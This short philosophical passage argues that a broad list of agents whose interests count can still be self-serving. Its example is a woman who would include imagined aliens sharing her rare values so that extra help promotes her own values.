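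A long list of included agents can be self-serving too. A woman whose values are rare on Earth might insist on including a vast population of imagined aliens who share her values. She would be asking everyone to help more kinds of agents, but most of the extra help would promote her own values.
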